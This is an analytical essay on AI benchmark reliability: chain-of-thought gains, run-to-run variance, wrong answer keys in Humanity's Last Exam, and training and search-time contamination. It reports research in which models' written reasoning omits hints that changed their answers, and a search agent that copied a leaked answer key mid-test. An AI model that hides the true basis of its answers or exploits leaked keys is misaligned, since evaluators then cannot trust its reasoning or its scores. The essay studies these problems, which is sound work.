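By late 2026, the full exam was no longer a standard benchmark everywhere. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, lists it among the "legacy evaluations" in its methodology, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, along with older tests of mathematics and science. The firm's main index instead uses HLE-Diamond, a subset of 1,000 questions, which counts for 10% of the index score. Half of these are labelled as reasoning questions and half as knowledge questions, a distinction the original exam did not make. Models take the test once, without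 tools.

### Answering with and without steps

The direct way to find out whether written steps cause the gains is to have the same model answer the same questions twice, once with steps and once without. For the models of 2022 to 2024, there were many such experiments. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, gathered the results of more than 100 papers and ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. (CoT is short for chain of thought.)

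Across the published results, written steps raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbol-manipulation tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, accuracy averaged 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without. On MMLU, a broad test of college subjects, almost all of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's reply. Sprague and colleagues concluded that steps mostly help a model carry out a calculation it has already planned, and that having a program do the calculation works better. The *HyperLogic* result with code fits this conclusion well.

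For logic exams like those behind LogiQA and ReClor, a gain of about seven points is useful but much smaller than the rise of 37 to 39 points between RoBERTa and QwQ. However, the seven-point gain was measured on older models that wrote short steps.

Ku's LSAT study tested newer models. Only two of the eight, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, allow users to switch off the long thinking phase before the answer. Both scored about 98% or 99% with it on. With it off, scores fell by up to 8 points, mostly on logical reasoning questions and less on reading comprehension. This is consistent with the written steps helping with logical reasoning.

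But it also means that these models could answer roughly nine in ten LSAT questions without a thinking phase. They may have written some reasoning in their visible replies, which the switch does not prevent, so the test could understate how much written steps help. Or most LSAT questions may be short enough for a strong model to answer with one sentence of reasoning or none. Training on long steps might also improve a model's quick answers, in which case turning off the thinking phase would not remove all the benefits of that training.

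The difference can be much greater on harder material. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, on six tasks, including Humanity's Last Exam. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model averaged 0.13 across the six tasks when it answered directly and 0.28 when it wrote out steps first. The tasks also include a number game and a programming test, where intermediate work obviously helps, so these averages don't show how much writing out steps helps on the exam.

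The launch scores of Humanity's Last Exam can't settle this either. Phan and colleagues asked every model, including GPT-4o, to write its reasoning before its answer, so they were comparing ordinary models that wrote some steps with reasoning models that wrote many more. The four reasoning models scored between 6.6% and 13.4%, and the other four between 2.7% and 4.6%. But the reasoning models were also newer, and Phan and colleagues had used three of the other four to filter out questions.

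### When longer steps don't help

On hard questions, a single model often does better when it writes more steps. On the hardest third of the main *HyperLogic* puzzles, Claude Opus 5 typically wrote about 73,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for puzzles it got right and fewer than 10,000 for those it got wrong. This model seems to fail mostly by stopping too early.

GLM-5.3 and Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro showed the opposite pattern, writing longer steps for wrong answers than for right ones at every level of difficulty. Their longer steps seem to be a sign that they were stuck. In 99 of its 585 attempts, GLM-5.3 reached its limit of 131,000 tokens without giving a usable answer. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also kept checking their work after reaching a complete answer, writing more than 6,000 further tokens on average.

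Comparing different models, length predicts very little:

| Model | Typical length of steps (tokens) | Puzzles fully right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22,300 | 77.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16,100 | 74.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39,600 | 51.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 52,700 | 45.6% |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 15,200 | 44.6% |

The two best models wrote less than half as much as GLM-5.3, and Doubao wrote the least and came last. These results don't show what would happen if GLM-5.3 were made to write less, because hard puzzles cause both long steps and wrong answers. Testing that requires changing the length on purpose. Potatmitis and colleagues did so by raising the models' reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much they write, and found that this raised the cost without reliably raising the score.

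They also tried ten ways of organising the steps for GPT-4.1 Nano. The best, an elaborate search that runs several attempts side by side, averaged 0.45, compared with 0.28 for plain written steps. Another search method, which follows one line of reasoning to its end before backing up, averaged 0.09. That was worse than answering directly and cost about 20 times as much.

Ku's study shows that writing out steps is not enough for a high score. DeepSeek trained two small models, about a hundredth the size of DeepSeek R1, to imitate R1's written steps. Their steps look much like R1's, with the same format and the same habit of going through the options. On the 633 LSAT logic questions, they scored 54% and 57%, against 97.8% for R1. In one question, an argument moves from playing cards to paper currency, and the solver must find the assumption it needs, which is that the cards were made of paper.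 R1 finds this assumption. The smaller imitator writes that the availability of playing cards in Massachusetts before 1690 "seems like a necessary assumption" and picks the wrong option.

### Do the written steps show what produced the answer?

If a model answers more questions correctly when it writes out steps, it is probably using them to do reasoning it can't do in a single pass. This gain is therefore evidence that the questions need several steps.

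Written steps can help in other ways, so this is not proof. They can help a model recall facts, which would explain the small gains on pure recall questions. A model might also choose an option immediately and then, much as people do, write a justification that looks like reasoning.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether a model's answers depend on its written steps. They cut the reasoning short at various points and made the model answer from what was left. They also inserted a mistake into the steps and had the model continue from there. If the answer never changes, it does not depend on the later steps. Of the eight tasks they tested, LogiQA showed more dependence on the steps than any other except a set of algebra problems. On some easy science questions, the answers hardly depended on the steps at all.

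They also replaced the steps with a row of dots, which gave the model the same extra computation but no reasoning to read. This did not help, so the content of the steps mattered, not just the extra computation. There is therefore fairly good evidence that written steps helped at least one 2023 model answer LogiQA questions. However, larger models tended to depend less on their steps.

Written steps can help a model reach its answer and still leave out something important. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note suggesting a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its steps mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In the remaining cases, the steps justified the answer in some other way, though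 it had come from the hint. Similarly, if a benchmark question's options contain a shortcut, a model might write a tidy derivation for an answer that came mostly from the shortcut.

Ku compared a small model's reasoning steps with the official LSAT explanations. For each of a question's five options, the steps earned one point for judging the option correctly and another if the reason matched the official one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the steps averaged 0.89 when the final answer was right and 0.47 when it was wrong.

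Some of that gap is automatic. A model that picks the wrong option has normally misjudged two options, the one it chose and the correct one, so it loses four of the ten points and can score at most about 0.6. To score 0.89 on the questions it got right, the model needed to give the official reason for about four of the five options, even if it judged every option correctly. Its right answers therefore usually came with good reasons, though this doesn't show that the reasons produced the answers.

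Ku then trained a copy of the model to predict this score from the steps, and used the copy to choose among five attempts at each question. This improved the results, again mostly in logical reasoning. So the steps contain information about whether an answer is right, which would be surprising if they played no part in producing it.

### The same model on another day

Most published scores come from one run or a few. Potatmitis and colleagues ran each combination of model, method and task 30 times. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two articles, the best method for organising the steps beat the second-best in 77% of paired runs, so comparing single runs would give the wrong order nearly one time in four. On the same task, o4-mini beat Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88% of runs.

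Potatmitis and colleagues found that this variation stayed about the same when they turned off random word choice, its usual suspected cause, and had the model always pick its most likely next word. Larger models and more reliable grading reduced the variation, while better prompts only raised the average score.

The number of questions also matters a great deal. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model always gets 80% of a test's questions the same way, right or wrong, and that the other 20% are coin flips. With *n* questions, the standard deviation of its score from run to run is

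√(0.2 × *n* × 0.25) / *n*

The standard error is 2.2 percentage points on 100 questions and about 0.4 on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. For the difference between two models with similar scores, it is about 1.4 times as large. A three-point lead may therefore be due to chance on a 100-question test, but almost certainly isn't on the full exam.

Real variation can be larger. On the 100 harder *HyperLogic* puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 13.7% without tools, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points across three runs. Claude Opus 5 ranked first with an average of 15.6%, but its 1.9-point lead over Sol is too small to be meaningful given that spread. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, which is why Potatmitis and colleagues used 30.

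### What a score predicts

Phan and colleagues wrote that a high score on Humanity's Last Exam would show expert-level performance on closed academic questions and knowledge of current science, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own. Unlike the exam's questions, research problems rarely have short answers that someone already knows.

A model's score on one task can be a poor guide to its score even on a similar task. *HyperLogic* tests this directly, because its main puzzles are harder versions of simpler ones. Undergraduates who had studied logic wrote the simple versions, and AI agents rewrote them with more rules, more irrelevant detail and several questions in place of one. The seven models scored between 83.9% and 89.8% on the simple versions and between 44.6% and 77.6% on the rewritten ones, where a puzzle counts as solved only if every answer is right.

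GLM-5.3 ranked third on the simple versions and second from last on the rewritten ones, while Claude Opus 5 rose from fifth to second. The correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.5, but with only seven models the true value could easily be much higher or lower. Scores on the simple versions were close to the maximum, where small differences between models are mostly noise, so those differences predict little even about performance on harder versions of the same puzzles.

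*ReasonBENCH* also supports this. Its breakdown of the variation in scores shows that models' relative performance depended a good deal on the benchmark and the individual question. DeepSeek R1 was among the better models in the launch results of Humanity's Last Exam, but in *ReasonBENCH* it had the lowest average of the 12 models and the most uneven results across the six tasks. Most of the other models were newer, which may explain part of its lower ranking, but such uneven results make a lead on one benchmark a poor guide to a model's place on the next. Much of what benchmark scores do predict probably comes from a model's general size and strength, which raise nearly all its scores together.

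## How many of the answer keys are wrong, and what does that do to scores?

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that builds AI agents for science, announced that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were probably wrong. The exam's organisers give lower but still substantial figures. Models are graded against the answer key, so a correct answer is marked wrong when it disagrees with a faulty key.

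### The FutureHouse audit

FutureHouse examined the exam's 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology. According to Ríos (2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*), it used Crow, an AI agent built on its PaperQA2 software, together with independent subject experts. Peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% were "nuanced", meaning that the verdict depended on how one reads the question.

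The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* calls the contradicted answers "incorrect or misleading", which is slightly stronger than the method supports, because a published paper can be wrong or out of date. A literature search also can't confirm answers that came from contributors' unpublished experiments. The audit leaves out mathematics, the exam's largest subject, where a proof can usually settle whether an answer is correct.

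Scale AI's page on *Humanity's Last Exam* describes an earlier "bug bounty" that invited the public to report errors until 21 March 2025. The organisers removed every correctly flagged error and finalised the exam at 2,500 questions on 3 April. Models scored about the same afterwards, so the corrections probably affected few questions. Both the original five-minute reviews and the bug bounty missed the errors that FutureHouse found in July.

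### What the organisers found

An appendix to *Humanity's Last Exam* reports two audits of 200 questions each. The organisers used the first to find common types of imprecise questions, and removed or revised similar ones before the second. They estimate that experts disagree with the official answer on 15.4% of the public questions. With a sample of 200, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way.

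In a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, with several reviewers per question, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. If one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed, the figure rises to 25%, which is not far from FutureHouse's 29%. So much of the gap between the two estimates comes from the rule for counting disagreements.

The rule matters because reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three reviewers independently objects to one sound question in ten. At least one reviewer will then object to 27% of the sound questions (1 − 0.9³), but a majority will object to only about 3%. But the exam's questions are so specialised that a lone dissenter may be the only reviewer who knows the subject, and a majority vote would then leave a wrong key in place.

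Disagreement with an answer therefore does not prove it wrong. For biology and chemistry, 18% to 29% seems a fair range for the share of doubtful answers. For the whole exam, even the organisers' own estimate of 15.4% comes to about 385 questions.

### Why filtering collects wrong keys

Adversarial filtering would increase the share of wrong keys even if the people writing the questions were very careful.

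Suppose contributors submit 100 questions and three have a wrong key. The filtering model solves 80% of the 97 sound questions, so 77.6 drop out and 19.4 remain. The three faulty questions also remain, because the model would match a wrong key only by making the same mistake as the contributor, which should be rare. The filter leaves 22.4 questions, and three of them, or 13%, have a wrong key.

The stronger the filtering model, the worse this gets:

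| Sound questions the filter solves | Questions left per 100 submitted | Share of those with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 3% |
| 50% | 51.5 | 6% |
| 80% | 22.4 | 13% |
| 95% | 7.9 | 38% |

These numbers are invented, but the real ones are similar. About 19% of the logged attempts stumped the models. If human review removed sound and faulty questions at the same rate, a final error rate of 15.4% would require wrong keys in only 2.9% of the attempts (0.19 × 0.154). FutureHouse's figure of 29% would require wrong keys in about 5.4%. Reviewers presumably caught faulty questions more often than sound ones, so the true starting rate was probably somewhat higher. Even so, the result can be explained without assuming that contributors were careless.

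The contributors' incentives also favored errors. A contributor who made a mistake saw every model "fail" the question and moved closer to a prize, while one whose correct question the models could solve had to make it harder.

### The ceiling on scores

A solver who knows everything still loses the questions with wrong keys. If *r* is the share of sound questions that a model solves, *e* the share of questions with a wrong key, and *m* the chance that the model happens to match a wrong key, then

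score = *r* × (1 − *e*) + *m* × *e*

For a perfect solver, *r* is 1 and *m* is close to 0, so the highest honest score is about 1 − *e*. That is about 85% at the organisers' error rate, and about 71% on the chemistry and biology questions at FutureHouse's rate.

Scores are still below the ceiling for the exam as a whole. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% on the 2,158 questions without images, the highest score on its page at the time. If 15.4% of the keys are wrong and the model's answers never match a wrong key, it solved about 66% of the questions with correct keys (55.5 / 84.6).

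A score above the ceiling could mean that the estimate of *e* was too high, or that the model made the same mistakes as the contributors, which is plausible when a multiple-choice question has one tempting wrong option. But if a model gave the same wrong number as the key on several exact-match questions, the most likely explanation would be that it had seen the key.

### Repairing 2,500 questions

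*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to repair the exam. The team works for the Chinese company Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Outside experts first judged each question's wording, answer and written solution separately. Several leading models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts then made the final decision on each question. When a question looked faulty but fixable, two independent teams of experts each proposed a repair, and models suggested others. The in-house experts then chose or combined them.

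The team approved 668 questions unchanged (27% of the exam), repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. About half of the questions it did not approve at first still had a valid answer. Some weren't approved because the team required positive evidence that a question was correct, and many of the 1,143 had a fault only in the written solution, which doesn't affect scores.

Among the questions that the team did not approve at first, it judged 36.8% of the mathematics answers to be wrong, close to the 38.2% in biology and medicine. The team doesn't break down the 668 approved questions by subject, but if they were spread proportionally, about 27% of all mathematics answers would be wrong, and about 28% in biology and medicine, which is close to FutureHouse's figure. The true share in mathematics may well be lower, but unpublished experiments can't explain the errors there.

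Some errors are clear. One question describes a patient with a complete palsy of the nerve that controls most eye movements, and the key places the damage in the reticular formation, a network of cells that runs through the brainstem. The right answer is the midbrain, where that nerve begins. The official formula for one mathematics question failed when the team worked out the first few cases by hand.

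Another repair is more debatable. In speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up language models, a "draft" model proposes the next words and a "target" model accepts or rejects them. The question asked what acceptance rate to expect if the same model plays both parts. The key was "less than 1", because the computer chip does the two calculations in slightly different ways, and the results differ a little. Zhai and colleagues changed it to "exactly 1", which is correct for the algorithm in theory:

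acceptance rate = min(1, *P*(target) / *P*(draft)) = 1

But the question was about a sanity check, and an engineer who ran one might well see a rate just below 1. The contributor may have been testing that practical knowledge. If so, the repair changed what the question was about, which the team's rules forbid.

### What the repairs did to scores

Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs, averaging five attempts per question. The last two columns cover only the questions whose wording or answer they changed.

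| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, repaired | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
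| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Faulty keys had lowered all seven models' scores on the whole exam by between 8 and 12 points, but they didn't change the ranking, at least in this group. The identical original scores for Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max look like a copying error.

The table can also be used to estimate the share of questions the team changed. If scores on the unchanged questions stayed the same, this share equals the gain on the whole exam divided by the gain on the changed questions. For GPT-5.2 this is 9.95 / 38.04 = 0.26, and four other models give the same figure. So about a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault in the wording or the answer. Some faults were minor notation errors that didn't necessarily prevent a correct answer, which helps explain why models scored 8% to 20% on these questions before the repairs.

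Grok, the weakest model, gained slightly more than Gemini, the strongest, although the simple formula for the ceiling predicts that strong models should gain most because they know more of the true answers. With a quarter of the questions changed, Grok must have scored about 24% on the rest of the exam, but it scored 43% on the repaired questions. Gemini scored almost the same on both, at 48% and 49%.

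One explanation is the filter, which kept only questions that the models were marked wrong on. A sound question had to be hard to get through, but a question with a wrong key could be easy, because correct answers were marked wrong. After the repairs, weaker models gained points on those easy questions.

The other explanation is that the repairs moved the answer keys towards what models tend to answer, which would raise scores even where the original key had been right. The team could send a question back to the experts when several strong models all failed it, while a wrong key that the models happened to agree with attracted less attention. Models also suggested some of the new answers. Human experts made the final decisions, which should have limited this bias, and Qwen3-Max gained no more than its competitors. The data can't separate the two explanations. Scores on the whole exam may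 also be lower because it still includes the uncertain questions.

The repairs also made the models look less overconfident. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28. A model that is sure of a right answer is scored as badly overconfident if the key is wrong, so faulty keys add to the apparent overconfidence that adversarial filtering already produces.

### Smaller and rolling versions

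FutureHouse released its own vetted subset, HLE Bio/Chem Gold. Such a subset has fewer errors, but vetting can also change what the test measures. If vetting favours answers that published papers support, it is more likely to keep questions whose answers a model can recall or look up, and to remove those based on unpublished laboratory work.

The organisers responded with HLE-Rolling, a version that they keep updating. Scale Labs reports a year of internal checks and feedback from outside experts, and says that some easy questions were replaced with harder ones from the private set. HLE-Rolling is meant to give researchers a benchmark to use once the best models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original. Correcting keys raises scores and adding harder questions lowers them, so a change in a model's score between the two versions doesn't show how many errors the organisers fixed.

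HLE-Diamond, the 1,000-question subset, has yet another mix of questions. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* calls it "refined and updated". Images appear in 272 of its questions, or 27%, about twice their share in the original exam. A score on HLE-Diamond may differ from an older score because of the subject mix, the images or the corrected keys.

Researchers can easily lose track of these differences. *ATLAS* (2026), which proposes a way for models to decide how much effort to spend on a question, reports results on the first 100 of the 668 approved questions. The published scores it reproduces for reference come from the questions that Zhai and colleagues repaired, so the two sets of results cover different questions. With 100 questions, its own results also have a margin of error of nearly ten points either way.

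### Exam questions from LogiQA and ReClor

LogiQA and ReClor should have a lower share of wrong keys. Examiners wrote the questions, and thousands of candidates had reason to complain about a wrong key because the exams decide who gets a government job or a place at law school. Nobody filtered the main sets to keep questions that models got wrong, so a 3% error rate among the original questions would stay at about 3%.

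High scores put a rough upper limit on the share of wrong answer keys, because a model that hasn't seen the answers will rarely match a wrong key. DeepSeek R1 scored 97.8% on the LSAT's logical reasoning questions, which suggests that at most about 2% of their keys are wrong. On the April 2025 exam, which the models could not have seen in training, one model agreed with every official answer.

Copying ReClor's questions from websites and books could have introduced mistakes, but it doesn't seem to have introduced many, because QwQ-32B did about as well on ReClor as on the LSAT questions. ReClor's questions each have one fewer wrong option, though, which could raise scores enough to hide a small number of copying errors. The majority vote of Kawabata and Sugawara's workers differed from the key on 8.5% of questions, but some of those differences must be the workers' mistakes.

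The evidence on LogiQA is weaker. QwQ scored 85.7% on LogiQA 2.0, so the answer key could be wrong on as many as one question in seven, though some of the misses were surely the model's own mistakes. At least a few questions are doubtful, such as the one about children's products, which has two defensible answers.

Translation probably didn't add many more errors, although one misplaced "only" can reverse a condition. The students who took the 2020 test scored only two points higher on the Chinese originals than on the English version. If the translators had spoiled, say, a tenth of the questions, the gap should have been wider.

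Wrong keys could be more common in the harder subsets. If 30 of ReClor's 1,000 test questions had wrong keys and all of them fell into the HARD set of 560, the error rate there would be 5.4% instead of 3%. LogiEval's hard version was filtered much more heavily and kept only about a quarter of the questions. If 3% of the original questions had wrong keys, up to 11.6% of the hard version could have them, which would be consistent with the below-chance score on one part of it.

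Wrong keys might also explain why the 12 models in a 2026 study all scored between 78.5% and 83% on the full LogiEval collection, where people scored 84%. If some keys are wrong or some questions have two defensible answers, even very different models would top out at about the same score. This is an inference, since we can't tell from the scores alone why a model lost a point.

Wrong keys probably can't explain the whole plateau, though. If they alone held the best models to 83%, about 17% of the keys would have to be wrong. People were marked with the same key, so to score 84% they would have had to answer almost every sound question correctly and match a few of the wrong keys by luck. More likely, wrong keys account for part of the missing 17 points, and difficult questions, ambiguous wording and the study's own doubtful figures account for the rest.

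A simple check would be to compare the models' wrong answers. If most of the 12 models chose the same option and the key lists a different one, an expert should review that question first. If they chose different wrong options, the question is more likely to just be hard.

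## Have the models already seen the questions?

Contamination usually raises a model's score, whereas wrong answer keys lower it. Models have had many chances to see the questions, because most of those in LogiQA and ReClor were on websites or in books before the benchmarks existed, and the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam published its questions with the answers.

### Three routes to the questions

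Developers first train a language model on a vast amount of text, much of it from the web, in a stage called pre-training. This text may include any test question that someone has posted online, often with the answer and a discussion, even if the developers didn't intend to include it.

Developers also deliberately use benchmark questions in later training. In *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment*, Liu and colleagues call training on datasets such as LogiQA "common practice" for teaching models basic reasoning. This is legitimate as long as the model sees only the training questions, of which LogiQA provides thousands. But later researchers have split the questions differently from the original team, putting about 85% of them in the training set. If they ignored the original split, about 85% of the original test questions are now training questions.

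Newer datasets make it harder to tell whether a model has already seen a question. LogiQA 2.0 contains new translations of the original questions, and LogiEval has civil service questions in Chinese. Unless each test set was checked against the older training sets, a model trained on the 2020 LogiQA dataset may be tested on the same puzzle in different words or another language.

Finally, a model with web access can find the answer during the test, which is called search-time contamination. It affects a particular test run rather than the benchmark itself, and it can happen even with a model that finished training before anyone wrote the question.

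Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, describe other ways a model can gain an advantage in training without reading the question. It may have read the documents the question's author used, or learned the outcome of an event the question asks it to predict. It may also have seen so many questions with the same pattern that it can skip the reasoning. The three researchers argue that keeping a benchmark secret prevents only exposure to the questions themselves. Secrecy would not have prevented even that exposure for LogiQA and ReClor, because the exam questions were already public.

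### Matching text and completing questions

The most direct way to detect exposure is to look for the questions in the training text. Outsiders rarely have that text, so *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) searched for them using a search engine and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. It found between 1% and 47% of the test questions, depending on the benchmark. Models did significantly better on the exposed questions in ARC and HellaSwag, but exposure made little difference on MMLU.

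Search engines limit the length of a query, so this method does not work for benchmarks with long passages. It also can't search private training data, and a match shows only that a page was available, not that a particular developer used it. The method can also miss reworded questions. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a fairly small model trained on reworded test questions matched GPT-4's score, but software that looks for shared strings of words did not flag them.

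Another method, which needs access only to the model, is to give it the start of a question and ask for the rest. One LogiQA question is about football players U, V, W, X, Y and Z. A model can complete that list from "U, V, W" without having seen the question. But it is unlikely to guess the rule that W plays only if X does, so reproducing that rule would be strong evidence that it had seen the question.

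A model's failure to complete a benchmark question proves much less than its success would. The model may remember an answer without being able to recite the question, and some developers train their models not to reproduce long texts. Angulo and colleagues conclude that such probing can't show that a closed model, whose training data only its developer can inspect, has never seen a benchmark. A report therefore often has to list whether the model has seen the questions as "unknown".

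### Old questions and newly written ones

Instead of looking for traces, researchers can write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score falls. Suppose a model has memorised a share *s* of the old questions and solves a share *r* of all the others. If the new questions are equally hard, then

old score = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*

new score = *r*

If a model scored 85% on the old questions and 80% on the new ones, *s* would be (0.85 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.25, meaning that it had memorised a quarter of the old questions. For a model that solves 98% of the new questions, memorising the same share would add only half a percentage point. The gap therefore measures how much exposure raised the score, but for a strong model it is a poor guide to how many questions the model had seen.

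In the best-known early comparison, researchers in 2024 wrote GSM1k, a new set of problems in the style of the school arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, and compared models' scores on the two. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) cites the comparison as evidence of contamination in a wide range of model families, though the models tested are now long out of date.

*AntiLeakBench* (2024) automated such comparisons by generating questions from facts that had recently changed. It sorted the questions by date, in two-month steps for the older models, and compared scores on those from before and after each model's training cutoff. This can show whether a score drops at the cutoff or declines gradually, which is more informative than a single gap between an old set and a new one.

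*LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a more recent example, tests agents that search the web. Its 335 questions depend on facts published in the 90 days before it was built. Without search, every agent answered fewer than 2% of them correctly. With search, the agents scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, an older benchmark of hard-to-find facts, and their ranking on BrowseComp did not reliably predict their ranking on the new benchmark.

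According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp's questions from memory, without searching. It could have done this without having seen the questions, because the facts had been on the web longer than the questions had. But new facts may also be harder to find, since fewer pages mention them, so memory may not explain the whole drop.

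Comparing a model's scores on old and new questions works only if the two sets are equally hard. Researchers can check this by testing people on both sets, or by testing an older model that can't have seen either. The next generation of models may also train on the new questions, which would then no longer be unseen.

### The exams behind LogiQA and ReClor

There is little direct evidence on whether models have memorised LogiQA or ReClor. Liu and colleagues attribute today's models' high scores partly to memorisation, but don't measure how much it contributes.

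The best evidence comes from the LSAT. In Ku's study, the top models had almost perfect scores even on a test released after their training cutoffs. Because these scores are so high, comparing them with scores on older LSATs can't show whether the models had memorised the older tests. But they do show that the models didn't need memorised answers to do well on the new one.

The 2022 civil service questions are the closest thing LogiQA has to a fresh test. GPT-4 scored lower on them than on the older questions, but this is weak evidence of contamination because RoBERTa's score dropped about as much, and RoBERTa dates from 2019, before LogiQA was translated into English. QwQ-32B did equally well on both sets, but it came out in 2025 and could have been trained on both.

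### Private questions in Humanity's Last Exam

A model that had memorised the public questions of Humanity's Last Exam should do noticeably worse on the organisers' private set.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* lists models released after the exam separately in its results table, because their developers had access to the questions. Of these models, GPT-5 scored 25.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 21.6% and Claude 4 Sonnet 7.8%. Claude 4 Sonnet did no better than OpenAI's o1 (8.0%), released before the exam, so access to the questions evidently did not mean a model had learned many of the answers.

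Scores on the private set could settle this more directly, but neither the *Nature* article nor *Humanity's Last Exam* reports any in its main text. Outside readers of these accounts therefore can't make the comparison the organisers kept that set for.

Even with scores on the private questions, a small memorisation effect would be hard to detect. Suppose the private set had 500 questions and a model scored about 50% on both the public and private sets. The margin of error on the difference would be nearly five points, enough to hide a gain of a few points. The comparison also works only if the two sets are equally hard. The organisers have since moved some of the harder private questions into HLE-Rolling, so the remaining ones may be easier.

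Although the private questions are unpublished, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have received them, because the filtering step sent every candidate question to their models. This doesn't mean that the companies trained on the questions, but it is a reason not to treat the private set as unseen.

### Answers found during the test

Han, one of the exam's organisers, and several colleagues at Scale AI tested search-time contamination in mid-2025. They gave the public questions to three Perplexity search agents, recorded every web page the agents retrieved, and looked for copies of the exam on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets.

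The agents came across such copies on 3.4% of the questions, or 80 to 86 questions per agent. One agent worked out its own answer, then found the official one in a copy and switched to it. Sonar Pro scored more than 10 points higher on the questions where it had found a copy than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research scored about 20 points higher.

That difference alone doesn't prove that the copies helped, because the agents may have found copies more often for easier questions. So Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again, and accuracy fell by about 15%. If this means percentage points, the copies added roughly half a point to the score on the whole exam (0.034 × 15). That is enough to reverse the ranking of two models with nearly equal scores, but small compared with the total benefit of search, which roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's score.

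The check for copies flagged only Hugging Face addresses that contained the letters "hle". It would rarely have flagged an unrelated page, but it missed copies and discussions on every other site. In another run, the agents could use only pages from before the exam's release. They scored lower than with unrestricted search but well above their scores without search. The drop may come partly from losing answers posted after the release and partly from losing other useful new pages.

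The 3.4% figure also applies only to Perplexity's agents. Agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their search tools couldn't read the site's previews. The figure measures how often the agents found copies of the exam. Chen et al. (2026) describe it as the exam leaking 3% of its answers on Hugging Face, but a single complete copy contains all the answers.

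Two standard protections had failed. The organisers require users to request access to the dataset, but people who had access posted public copies. The dataset also contains a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the file and exclude it from training, but some people removed it from their copies. Han and colleagues asked for several copies to be taken down or restricted, so repeating the experiment might give a lower figure.

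### Later cases of search-time contamination

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, examined the content of the pages as well as their addresses. They distinguished between search results that only list a suspicious address, pages that contain the question, and pages that contain both the question and the answer. Most of their questions came from medical exams, which many study sites reproduce, but 149 were medical and biological questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

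The table shows how often agents found a page with the question and its answer. The last column estimates how much copying those answers could have raised the score. The estimate is the share of questions whose answers the agent found, multiplied by the share of all questions it got wrong without search. This assumes the questions it found were of average difficulty.

| Agent and questions | Answer found | Score without search | Score with search | Gain that copying could explain |
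|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research, 100 from MedQA | 60% | 97% | 99% | 1.8 points |
| Step Deep Research, 100 from MedQA | 9% | 92% | 93% | 0.7 points |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, MedMCQA | 24% | 72.5% | 87.3% | 6.7 points |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, 149 from Humanity's Last Exam | 2% | 15.4% | 24.8% | 1.7 points |

Gemini's searches turned up the answers to most of its questions but barely improved its score, because it could already answer nearly all of them without searching. Tongyi's gain from search on both of its question sets was much larger than copying answers would explain, so most of it probably came from ordinary research.

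The software that detected leaked answers for Tongyi missed about one in six leaks when the researchers compared it with human judgements on another benchmark, so the true effect may be somewhat larger than the table shows.

Wang and colleagues report that contamination raised scores by up to 4% on Humanity's Last Exam, but this seems too high. The figure matches the gap between Tongyi's overall score (24.8%) and its score on the 77 questions for which no suspicious address appeared (20.8%), but those 77 may have been harder. Tongyi found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions. If it would have missed all three without those answers, the leak added two points to its score.

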